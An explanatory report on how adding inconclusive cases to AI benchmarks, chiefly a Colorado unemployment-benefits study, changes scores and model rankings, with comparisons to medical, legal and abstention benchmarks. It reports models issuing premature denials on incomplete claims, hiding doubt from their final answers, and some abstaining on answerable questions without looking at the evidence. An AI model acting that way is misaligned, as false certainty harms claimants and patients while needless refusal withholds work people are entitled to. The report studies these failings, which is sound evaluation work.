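Philosophers of law disagree about whether such questions have a correct answer. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may not settle whether a toy car counts, so a judge has to make a choice that the law leaves open. Ronald Dworkin replied, in "Hard Cases" (1975) and later essays, that judges must also consider the principles that best justify the existing law, and that these almost always favor one side.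 "Cannot determine" can therefore be an accurate description of the law on Hart's view, but on Dworkin's it usually means that the person answering has not found the answer, which makes it abstention from ignorance and not deferral. This disagreement doesn't affect the pay-cut case, since even Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, would need to know whether the worker objected.

Some medical test items are about patients for whom the guidelines give no directive, and the correct answer then depends on the wording of the question. "Cannot determine" is a reasonable answer if the question is what the doctor should do according to the guidelines. But if the question is simply what the doctor should do, there may still be good reasons for one treatment.

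A question with a false premise is different again, because no further facts could make it answerable. If the file shows that the worker quit, and the question asks how long the worker's dismissal delays benefits, the best reply is that the worker was not dismissed. "Cannot determine" would wrongly suggest that someone should keep looking for the number of weeks.

### Courts have to decide anyway

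Roman judges could sometimes decline to decide a case, although a lawyer might object that no case is inconclusive because the law always produces an answer in the end. Aulus Gellius recounts in *Attic Nights* that he once had to judge a dispute over money in which the claimant had no documents or witnesses. Gellius swore that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*) and was released from the case. Modern courts generally can't do this. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice.

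Article 4 is about gaps in the law. For gaps in the evidence, courts rely on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a point remains unproven. If the worker in the pay-cut case has to prove the objection and offers no evidence of one, the worker loses, and "ineligible" is the correct answer.

The result depends on who bears the burden of proof. An employer who dismisses someone for misconduct usually has to prove it. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *City of Arvada v. Industrial Commission of State* (1985), a city had dismissed a police officer and contested his claim. The court held that a claimant must first establish eligibility, but that an employer who alleges misconduct must then prove it. Connolly's memo puts the same burden on employers in Massachusetts, and *Chapter 8* (2020) of that state's adjudication handbook sets the standard at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning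 more likely than not. The Vermont Department of Labor's *Burden of Proof Information* also requires the employer to prove misconduct.

A worker who quits usually bears the burden of proof. Massachusetts and Vermont require the worker to show good cause for leaving. In Vermont, the employer may first have to prove that the worker quit, as *Michael Deuso v. Department of Labor* explains. Colorado's rule for the pay-cut case is less clear. *City of Arvada* gives the claimant the initial burden, but in *Musgrave* the same court held that the commission had no basis for denying benefits without a finding that the worker had acquiesced.

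Whether evidence is missing or evenly balanced can matter too. Under the Connolly memo, an adjudicator who cannot choose between two equally credible accounts must approve the claim, because Massachusetts law requires officials to interpret the scheme in favor of the unemployed. A worker who quit and offers no evidence of good cause would presumably lose, while one whose evidence exactly balances the employer's would win.

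These rules produce definite answers, but they apply only after the parties have had a chance to provide evidence. Until then, the agency must investigate. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook, a state agency may not shift this responsibility to the worker or the employer. If the agency asks for information by phone or email, it must allow at least two business days for a reply. If nothing arrives, it must try again before deciding based on what is in the file.

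The correct answer to a question can therefore change over time. An adjudicator who has not yet contacted the worker should say that eligibility cannot be determined. A week later, if the worker has not answered two requests, the adjudicator should decide the claim, even if the file contains no new evidence.

Later stages also allow for missing information. In Colorado, a claim can go from a deputy to a hearing officer, then to an appeals panel and finally to the Court of Appeals. In *Jones v. ICAO* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2024), a dismissed T-Mobile employee complained that the hearing officer had not fully developed the record. But the officer had asked him whether he needed a postponement to consider more evidence, and he had said no. The officer then had to resolve the conflicts in the evidence and decide. Appeal judges can send a case back if the findings are incomplete, as they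 did in *Musgrave* and in a case where the commission had made no findings about why the worker's job had ended (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1987).

An investigator may defer a decision while the file is open, but a judge who has heard all the evidence generally must decide. Deferral is also common in practice. Afane and colleagues cite a recent study of unemployment insurance in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims.

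A benchmark's prompt should therefore state the model's role and whether anyone can still gather evidence. The standard prompt in the Colorado study does neither. It describes the model as an expert on the state's unemployment law and requests a "clear determination". Afane and colleagues want to help adjudicators who are still collecting facts, so "inconclusive" is a sensible answer key for their purpose. But if a model answered the pay-cut question with "Ineligible, because the claimant has not shown an objection", that would be scored as a premature determination, although it could be a defensible final ruling if the burden of proof is on the worker. A denial in a misconduct case could not be defended the same way, because there the employer has to supply the missing proof. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "The agency can still contact both parties", would make clear which answer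 is correct.

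## What happens to scores and rankings when inconclusive cases are added?

Adding inconclusive cases lowers overall scores sharply and can change which model ranks first. In the Colorado study, four AI systems decided 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly but deferred on only 8% to 30% of the inconclusive ones. GPT 5.2 ranked third on the complete cases and first on the whole test.

### How the Colorado test works

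Some of the 250 questions that Afane and colleagues wrote are about a legal provision in general. Others describe a worker's situation, such as quitting a job or losing it for misconduct, and ask whether the worker is eligible.

The test has 111 complete cases and 139 inconclusive ones. The team made each inconclusive case by removing one to four critical facts from a complete scenario, without adding anything that would disqualify the worker. A system gets credit for deferring on an inconclusive case whether or not it names the right missing fact.

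Every system used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The passages came from the same legal materials for every system, so none could do better just because it had different guidance.

Three of the systems are general-purpose models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. The fourth, NotebookLM, is a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads.

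These models date from late 2025 and are no longer among the strongest. In the research organization Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second of 142 models at its release in September 2025 but 77th of 241 in late 2026 (*Claude Sonnet 4.5*). Gemini 3 Pro dropped from first of 147 in November 2025 to 55th of 240 (*Gemini 3 Pro*), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped from second of 151 in December 2025 to 44th of 242 (*GPT-5.2*). The Colorado scores therefore describe the leading models of a year ago, and newer ones may defer more or less often.

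### Scores with the standard prompt

| System | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | All 250 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 42% |

The deferral rate may be low partly because the standard prompt includes a request for a "clear determination" and doesn't mention "inconclusive" as a possible answer.

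A system that decided every complete case correctly but never deferred would score 111 out of 250, or 44%. NotebookLM scored the same and Sonnet 4.5 slightly less. Neither could have gained much by applying the law more accurately, because they lost points mostly on cases where the correct response was to defer.

Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, or 68%. It deferred in about 11 and presumably approved the claim in the other 34 or so. A premature denial can leave an unemployed worker without income, and a premature approval can lead the agency to demand the money back. Some of the 94 denials might be defensible as final rulings if the worker had quit, but the published results don't separate workers who quit from those who were dismissed.

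On complete cases, the four systems correctly classified 90% to 96% of ineligible workers and 75% to 91% of eligible ones. This is consistent with a general tendency toward denial, although the balance between premature denials and premature approvals varied by model.

The number of missing facts also mattered. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70% of the cases with four facts missing, but on 30% of inconclusive cases overall, so it must have deferred on fewer than 30% of the cases with one to three facts missing. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred on 7% of the cases with one fact missing.

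This pattern makes sense, since the pay-cut file would look almost complete if it lacked only the worker's objection, but the gaps would be hard to overlook if it also lacked the size of the cut, the reason for it and the local pay rate. A benchmark writer can therefore get higher deferral rates from the same models by removing more facts from each case. This makes a deferral rate of 30% hard to interpret unless readers know how much was missing.

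### Telling the models to defer

Afane and colleagues also tested an enhanced prompt, the more detailed one that let models assume routine conditions, such as past earnings, were met. It told the models to check each statutory requirement, deadline and threshold, and not to assume any unstated facts beyond these routine conditions. If critical information was missing, they were to answer "Inconclusive" and name the missing facts.

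| System with the enhanced prompt | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases | All 250 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 68% | 90% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 44% | 64% |

All three models deferred far more often on inconclusive cases, but GPT 5.2 became worse at complete ones. Its percentages work out to about 83 more correct deferrals and about 19 fewer correct decisions.

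A model that defers more on inconclusive cases tends to decide fewer complete cases correctly. Afane and colleagues call this the determination-deferral trade-off. One likely reason is that every file omits something. A model told to look for gaps will find some in complete cases too, and it may treat a harmless omission as decisive.

The evidence for the trade-off comes mostly from GPT 5.2. Gemini 3 lost only 2 percentage points (about two cases) on complete cases and gained 50 points on inconclusive ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both.

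The team then used GPT 5.2 to test five established prompting methods, each in two versions. The ordinary version used the enhanced prompt, and the other added more explicit instructions to identify missing information.

| Method | Complete: ordinary | Complete: with gap instructions | Inconclusive: ordinary | Inconclusive: with gap instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning step by step) | 87% | 74% | 57% | 87% |
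| Tree-of-thoughts (exploring several lines of reasoning) | 81% | 53% | 64% | 96% |
| Self-consistency (taking the most common of several answers) | 85% | 72% | 58% | 84% |
| Reflexion (criticizing and revising an answer) | 84% | 50% | 56% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate (several copies of a model arguing) | 76% | 50% | 49% | 87% |

The gap instructions raised deferral on inconclusive cases by 26 to 38 points and lowered accuracy on complete cases by 13 to 34 points. The trade-off appeared with all five methods, but they all ran on the same model, so the results are weak evidence about other models.

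A model's score also depends heavily on its prompt. GPT 5.2 deferred on 30% to 96% of the inconclusive cases, depending on the prompting method. That range is much wider than the 22-point gap between the best and worst of the four systems with the standard prompt, so a different prompt could change the ranking.

### SPEC, the checklist method

SPEC, the chain of prompts that looks for gaps before deciding, scored 89% on both complete and inconclusive cases. It first retrieves the relevant law. One prompt then turns the law into a checklist of requirements, a second compares each requirement with the facts, and a third reviews the comparison.

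SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5, which had deferred on only 8% of inconclusive cases with the standard prompt and 44% with the enhanced one. Separating the steps seems to help. When Afane and colleagues merged the second and third prompts, accuracy on inconclusive cases fell to 70%, and when they merged all three, it was 75%. Accuracy on complete cases stayed within 6 points of the full method's in both merged versions.

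The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least on this test. But the same team designed SPEC and the questions, and SPEC's rules closely match the way the inconclusive cases were made. For example, if a file doesn't mention a factor that the statute requires officials to consider, SPEC treats that factor as a gap. SPEC might do worse on files written by someone else. It also needs more computation than a single prompt. When other models ran SPEC, they kept some of their earlier tendencies. GPT 5.2 still deferred more readily, and Gemini 3 still decided more readily.

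### How the mix changes the ranking

The mix, p, is the share of a benchmark's items that are inconclusive. If a model scores C on complete cases and I on inconclusive ones, its overall score is

S = (1 − p) × C + p × I.

In the Colorado test, p is 139/250, or about 0.56. The scores below for other values of p are calculated from the published tables, which round to the nearest percentage point. The calculations assume that the difficulty of each type of case stays the same as its share changes.

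Suppose model A is better on complete cases and model B is better on inconclusive ones. B overtakes A when p exceeds

p* = (C_A − C_B) ÷ [(C_A − C_B) + (I_B − I_A)].

With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 leads GPT 5.2 by 5 points on complete cases and trails it by 15 on inconclusive ones. The two models therefore tie when 25% of the cases are inconclusive (5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.25), and GPT 5.2 ranks higher once the share exceeds that. If one model is better on both types of case, it ranks higher at every mix, as Gemini 3 does against Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt.

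The enhanced prompt produces a complete reversal. On complete cases, the order is Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2. On inconclusive cases, it is GPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Sonnet 4.5. Each pair of models therefore has a crossing point:

- Gemini 3 overtakes Sonnet 4.5 at p = 0.09.
- GPT 5.2 overtakes Sonnet 4.5 at p = 0.32.
- GPT 5.2 overtakes Gemini 3 at p = 0.44.

| Mix (p) | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | GPT 5.2 | Highest score |
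|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 88% | 68% | Sonnet 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 81% | 83% | 72% | Gemini 3 |
| 0.40 | 72% | 79% | 77% | Gemini 3 |
| 0.56 | 64% | 75% | 80% | GPT 5.2 |

Any of the three models can come first, depending on how many inconclusive cases the benchmark writer includes. SPEC scores 89% on both types of case, so the mix doesn't affect its score.

The mix of complete and inconclusive cases also affects which prompt is better for a given model. The enhanced prompt lowers GPT 5.2's score by 17 points on complete cases and raises it by 60 on inconclusive ones, so it improves the overall score only if more than 22% of cases are inconclusive. An agency whose files were nearly always complete would get more correct answers from GPT 5.2 with the standard prompt.

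### Why the added cases have so much influence

Each item counts equally, but items on which models differ more affect the ranking more. With the standard prompt, the four systems score from 84% to 90% on complete cases and from 8% to 30% on inconclusive ones.

The gap between GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 shows the effect. GPT 5.2 is 1 point ahead on complete cases and 22 points ahead on inconclusive ones, so its overall lead is

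0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 22 ≈ 12.7 points.

The complete cases contribute less than half a point of this. Someone who saw only those cases would consider the two models about equal.

Inconclusive cases could affect the order more than all the others together, even if they made up only a quarter of the items. The 22-point range carries more weight than the 6-point range once p exceeds 6 ÷ (6 + 22), or about 0.21.

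### Which differences are larger than sampling error?

With a different set of 250 questions, the scores would have come out somewhat differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

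SE = √[s(1 − s) ÷ n].

For the difference between two models, the simplest formula is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

With the standard prompt, GPT 5.2 scores 30% on 139 inconclusive cases and Gemini 3 scores 15%. Their standard errors are 3.9 and 3.0 points, so the standard error of the 15-point difference is 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 5 to 25 points. GPT 5.2's lead on these cases is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

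The same calculation gives these results for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, complete: Gemini 3 over GPT 5.2 | 5 | −4 to 14 | No |
| Standard prompt, inconclusive: GPT 5.2 over Gemini 3 | 15 | 5 to 25 | Yes |
| Standard prompt, inconclusive: GPT 5.2 over Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 13 to 31 | Yes |
| Enhanced prompt, complete: Sonnet 4.5 over Gemini 3 | 2 | −6 to 10 | No |
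| Enhanced prompt, complete: Gemini 3 over GPT 5.2 | 20 | 9 to 31 | Yes |
| Enhanced prompt, inconclusive: GPT 5.2 over Gemini 3 | 25 | 16 to 34 | Yes |
| Enhanced prompt, inconclusive: Gemini 3 over Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 10 to 32 | Yes |
| GPT 5.2, complete: standard prompt over enhanced prompt | 17 | 6 to 28 | Yes |

With the standard prompt, no model is clearly better than another on complete cases. GPT 5.2 might be just as good as Gemini 3 on these, in which case adding any share of inconclusive cases would put GPT 5.2 ahead, but there would be no earlier ranking to reverse. The evidence for a reversal is much stronger with the enhanced prompt, where GPT 5.2 is clearly worse than both other models on complete cases and clearly better on inconclusive ones.

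The crossing points are imprecise. One way to estimate a range for each is to find every mix at which the difference between the two models is within its margin of error. For Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with the standard prompt, this range is 0 to about 0.59, so the figure of 0.25 is only a rough guide. With the enhanced prompt, the range is about 0.26 to 0.60 for the same two models, 0.20 to 0.43 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2, and 0 to 0.38 for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. The study's own mix of 0.56 falls inside both ranges for Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, so GPT 5.2's overall lead over Gemini 3 is not clear with either prompt, although it clearly leads on inconclusive cases.

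These estimates may be too cautious because they ignore the fact that all the models answered the same questions. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. If they tend to find the same questions hard, this gives a smaller standard error:

√[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation].

The published tables contain only averages, so the correlation is unknown. If it were 0.5, the margin of error on Gemini 3's 5-point lead on complete cases would fall from about 9 points to 6. That lead would still not be clear, but GPT 5.2's overall lead of about 6 points with the standard prompt would become clear. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's method to tests that compare more than two models at once. Such tests would suit the Colorado data.

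The estimates could also be too optimistic because several questions may share a scenario. Afane and colleagues made the inconclusive cases by removing facts from complete scenarios. A model that misunderstands one scenario could get all of its questions wrong, so the test would provide less evidence than 250 independent questions. Miller found that adjusting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test and by about 3 on another. If the adjustment doubled the standard errors here, GPT 5.2's 15-point lead over Gemini 3 with the standard prompt would no longer be clear. Its 22-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 would still be clear, as would its leads over both models on inconclusive cases with the enhanced prompt.

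Sampling error does not measure how closely the questions resemble real claims. Afane and colleagues note that in real files, information is often ambiguous rather than absent, the parties contradict each other, and people may disagree about which facts matter legally. They tested one program in one state and did not test adjudicators working with a system over several exchanges.

### A system that always defers

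A system that answered "cannot determine" to every question would get all 139 inconclusive cases right and all 111 complete ones wrong, for a score of 56%. All four systems scored lower than this with the standard prompt. GPT 5.2 scored 54%, and the difference could be sampling error, but the other systems were clearly lower. With the enhanced prompt, all three models beat this baseline.

The always-defer baseline scores p, so its score rises with the share of inconclusive cases. Afane and colleagues suggest that this share is higher in practice than in their test, citing the 87% of claims in which adjudicators sought more facts. They conclude that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be greater in real work.

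The 87% comes from a trial of an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions for workers and employers. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, and most claims went to four adjudicators each. The adjudicators used the tool in some weeks and not in others. They produced 788 drafts and chose to follow up in 87% of claims, both with and without the tool.

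This rate does not apply to unemployment claims in general, because the trial included only claims that began with a worker quitting. That excluded undisputed layoffs, which may need little or no follow-up. The researchers also selected claims partly by whether the original adjudicator had sent follow-up questions. The labor department chose the eight adjudicators, who were relatively experienced and worked without the pressure of a backlog. Magesh and colleagues suggest that taking part in a trial may also have made them more careful.

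A follow-up also doesn't prove that a case is inconclusive. An adjudicator might ask a question to confirm something the file already makes clear, or to give the employer a chance to respond. The 87% therefore illustrates how high p might be among claims like these, but the true share could be quite different.

If p were 0.87 and the scores on each type of case stayed the same, the overall scores would be:

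| System | Score at p = 0.56 | Score at p = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 56% | 87% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 54% | 37% |
| Sonnet 4.5, enhanced prompt | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, enhanced prompt | 75% | 68% |
| GPT 5.2, enhanced prompt | 80% | 87% |
| GPT 5.2, tree-of-thoughts with gap instructions | 77% | 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

SPEC's advantage over the standard prompts would grow, as Afane and colleagues expect. But its lead over GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt would shrink from 9 points to 2. Tree-of-thoughts with gap instructions would overtake SPEC, despite getting only 53% of complete cases right.

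At this mix, GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt would score the same as a system that sends every claim back for more investigation without reading the file. GPT 5.2 decides about two-thirds of complete cases correctly, while the other system would send back even the claims that were ready for a decision. Their scores would match because accuracy counts an unneeded deferral and a premature determination as one error each, even though the consequences may differ.

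Copying the 87% mix would also make a benchmark's scores on complete cases less precise. A 250-question test would have only about 33 complete cases, and a score of 85% on them would have a margin of error of about 12 points, twice the range of the four systems' complete-case scores with the standard prompt.

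## Do other tests find the same?

Other tests also find that AI models often give definite answers to questions they should leave open, although several of the newest models rarely did so in a recent test on satellite images. There is less evidence that inconclusive cases change which model ranks first. Many tests report only averages or include very few such cases, so the Colorado study is the clearest example of a reversal.

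### Legal questions with missing facts

The legal test most like Colorado's is SG-LegalClarify, which covers Singapore law. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built it with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a version with those facts restored. This makes 1,860 scenarios, of which 41% are inconclusive.

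In one example, someone caught speeding on an expressway asks what penalty to expect. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. A model that names a penalty straight away has made a premature determination.

In Scale's test, a model can question a simulated user before it answers, whereas the Colorado models had to respond to the file as it stood. The right first response to an inconclusive scenario is to ask about the missing facts. Scale tested 19 models, with and without web search. Without search, they asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked unneeded questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios.

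The 39% measures something different from the much higher Colorado figure, where four systems with the standard prompt failed to defer on 85% of inconclusive cases on average. In Singapore's test, a model that asks any clarifying question isn't counted in the 39%, even if the question doesn't address the missing facts that matter. In the pay-cut case, it could ask about the worker's job title and never find out whether the worker objected. On average, the models asked about only 39% of the relevant missing facts (the matching percentage is a coincidence).

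Models often reached a wrong answer even after asking the right questions. In trials with web search where the model had asked about every missing fact, Scale found that it reached the correct legal conclusion 55.6% of the time, an incorrect one 32.1% of the time and no conclusion 12.3% of the time. One likely reason is poor knowledge of the law, since models with web search met only 56.5% of the grading criteria on recalling the correct rules. Sehwag doesn't give the models' accuracy on the same cases with every fact supplied at the start, so it is unclear how much having to gather facts hurt them.

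*GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), another recent legal dataset, includes 334 questions on Canadian law that omit decisive information. These questions could test whether models defer, but the paper scores answers on their similarity to a reference text and the accuracy of their quotations, and reports no results on deferral.

### Psychiatric notes and medical exams

In medical tests, models give premature answers even when the prompt invites them to decline. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. Nine models then read the full notes and were told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose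 notes were insufficient.

That rate depends on a small part of the dataset. The two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were insufficient, and they disagreed about the other 10%. Depending on how the third psychiatrist ruled, the dataset had between about 94 and 200 insufficient notes. The disagreements also show that sufficiency is sometimes a matter of judgment in psychiatry, whereas in the pay-cut case a written rule requires the objection.

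In a second experiment, the models saw each note one section at a time, starting with the patient's symptoms. The models often gave a diagnosis before the psychiatrists thought there was enough information, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than the ones the models made on time. The models rarely asked for more information unless the prompt mentioned that option, much as the Colorado models rarely deferred until a prompt told them to.

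Presacan and colleagues also found the determination-deferral trade-off. Prompts that encouraged caution reduced premature diagnoses, but they also made models decline more cases in which a diagnosis was possible. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports a similar effect. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt made 13 models decline a combined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered.

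The format of a question can affect a model's caution more than missing information does. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made four versions of multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks:

| | Key details present | Key details removed |
|---|---|---|
| **No option to abstain** | Original question | Incomplete question |
| **Option to abstain** | Original question with an extra option | Incomplete question with an extra option |

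They measured uncertainty by how many options a model would have to keep to have a 90% chance of including the correct one. Adding an option to abstain generally raised this number much more than removing key details did. A model could therefore look cautious because the test included an option to abstain.

This experiment has a weakness, because a language model chose which details to remove. Some of the altered questions may still have had a single best answer, and a model that stayed confident about those would have been right.

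Tests also differ in what they count as a premature answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which reveals the evidence in a medical case in stages, counts a decision as premature only if it is both early and wrong. An early guess that happens to be right would count as premature in the Colorado study but not here, so the same model would tend to have a lower rate of premature answers under this definition.

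### Australian guidelines that give no directive

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidizes and when children should be vaccinated. For five of the questions, all on vaccination, the guideline deliberately gives no directive, so the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

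The prompt told the models to mark a question "abstain" if the current Australian rules did not let them answer it, but across the 28 models, 115 of 140 answers (82%) gave a directive anyway.

Each of the five open questions is paired with a question on the same topic that the guideline settles. A model passes a pair if it gives no directive on the open question and commits to an answer on the settled one. Models passed only 23 of 140 pairs. Most failures came from the open questions, where only 25 answers withheld a directive.

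Here the gap is in the guideline, not in the patient's file, and a model might handle one problem well and the other badly. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test in which models audit health records, has a separate verdict for each: "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" and "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous". That distinction would make results like Epstein's easier to compare with Colorado's.

The 82% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only five questions. One badly worded question could affect 28 of the 140 answers. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys alone, and no independent clinician has reviewed them yet.

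Epstein originally classified a sixth vaccination question as open, then decided that the guideline did settle it. Nine models had already given the answer that now counts as correct, which would have been a premature determination under the original label. Another answer key relied on a 2017 source that a newer guideline had replaced, so 19 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule until Epstein corrected the key.

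### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

In 2025, the broadest evidence on abstention came from *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack necessary context, and others have false premises, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. *AbstentionBench* created unanswerable math and science questions by deleting the background from existing problems and keeping only the final question.

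The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1, for example, abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Reasoning models did worse. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering, often by rewarding correct final answers. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. One possible explanation is that training on problems with definite answers, like an ordinary benchmark, never rewards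 a model for declining to answer.

Two models are a small sample, and both are now old, but a larger comparison found the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used questions from AbstentionBench and math problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing.

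Overall, the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, and the ordinary versions were better at abstaining, although most of the second result came from four of the six pairs. In a separate experiment, 83 people classified a small set of similar questions as answerable or unanswerable. They were more accurate on the answerable questions, but they recognized when to abstain more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

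The reasoning models often noticed that something was missing. They typically mentioned it within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then kept going and sometimes answered anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore retrained four small models with this reward:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × e.

Here acc is 1 for a correct final response, including a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. The penalty e is the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first identifies the missing information. A model that identifies the missing information halfway through, continues to the end and then guesses scores 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it stops at that point and abstains, it scores close to 1.

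The paper's abstract reports an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, and its results section reports a rise in recall of 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Simply rewarding correct final responses, including correct abstentions, also increased abstention. A model that can notice missing information may therefore still score low because of what its training rewarded.

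All these models are small, but some evidence comes from a larger one. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models that plan a robot's actions abstain when they should. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 abstained less when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

### Do newer models still answer too often?

Many do. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told the models they could answer "none". Eleven models still chose one of the remaining options on 12% to 98% of the questions.

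*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before answering, as the Colorado systems did. Ten models correctly abstained on 50.9% of its unanswerable questions. Each question begins with a short description of a game player's situation, and when the researchers removed this description, the rate rose to 57.4%. Background details seem to make a question look more answerable than it is. This is relevant to benefits claims, which usually contain many details that do not affect the outcome.

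Some newer models have the opposite problem: they abstain on questions that have a correct answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, abstention rates on questions with a correct option ranged from 0% to 63% across eight models. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

The best results for newer models come from *EarthRecord* (2026), in which AI agents use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Twelve of the questions lack enough evidence to answer, and each model tried each of them three times, for 36 runs per model. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36. Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

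Abstaining on the other questions counts as an error. These include recognition questions, on which the models differed much more:

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 runs | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

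GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra usually abstained on recognition questions without opening any of the images available to them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol recognized nearly all the cases where the evidence was insufficient, and rarely abstained unnecessarily.

These results suggest that the Colorado scores may underestimate today's best models. But twelve questions on satellite images are weak evidence about legal files, and how often a model abstains varies from test to test. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 0.7% of AusClinBench's settled questions, compared with 38.8% of the recognition questions in EarthRecord.

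### Do the rankings change?

AusClinBench provides the most detailed comparison of rankings, although it changes the scoring rather than adding inconclusive cases. Epstein scores 28 models on 137 settled questions and reports both accuracy and the rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers from a model that did not decline. A decline counts as neither a correct answer nor a confident error. The ranks below are calculated from the published scores of all the models.

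| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Confident errors | Rank by accuracy | Rank by fewest confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 1.5% | 12.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% | 21 | 13 (tied) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 25 | 15 |

The leading models rank in the same order by accuracy and by rate of confident errors because they almost never decline to answer. When a model answers every question, its rate of confident errors is 100% minus its accuracy. The differences among Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 could all be due to chance, so their order is uncertain.

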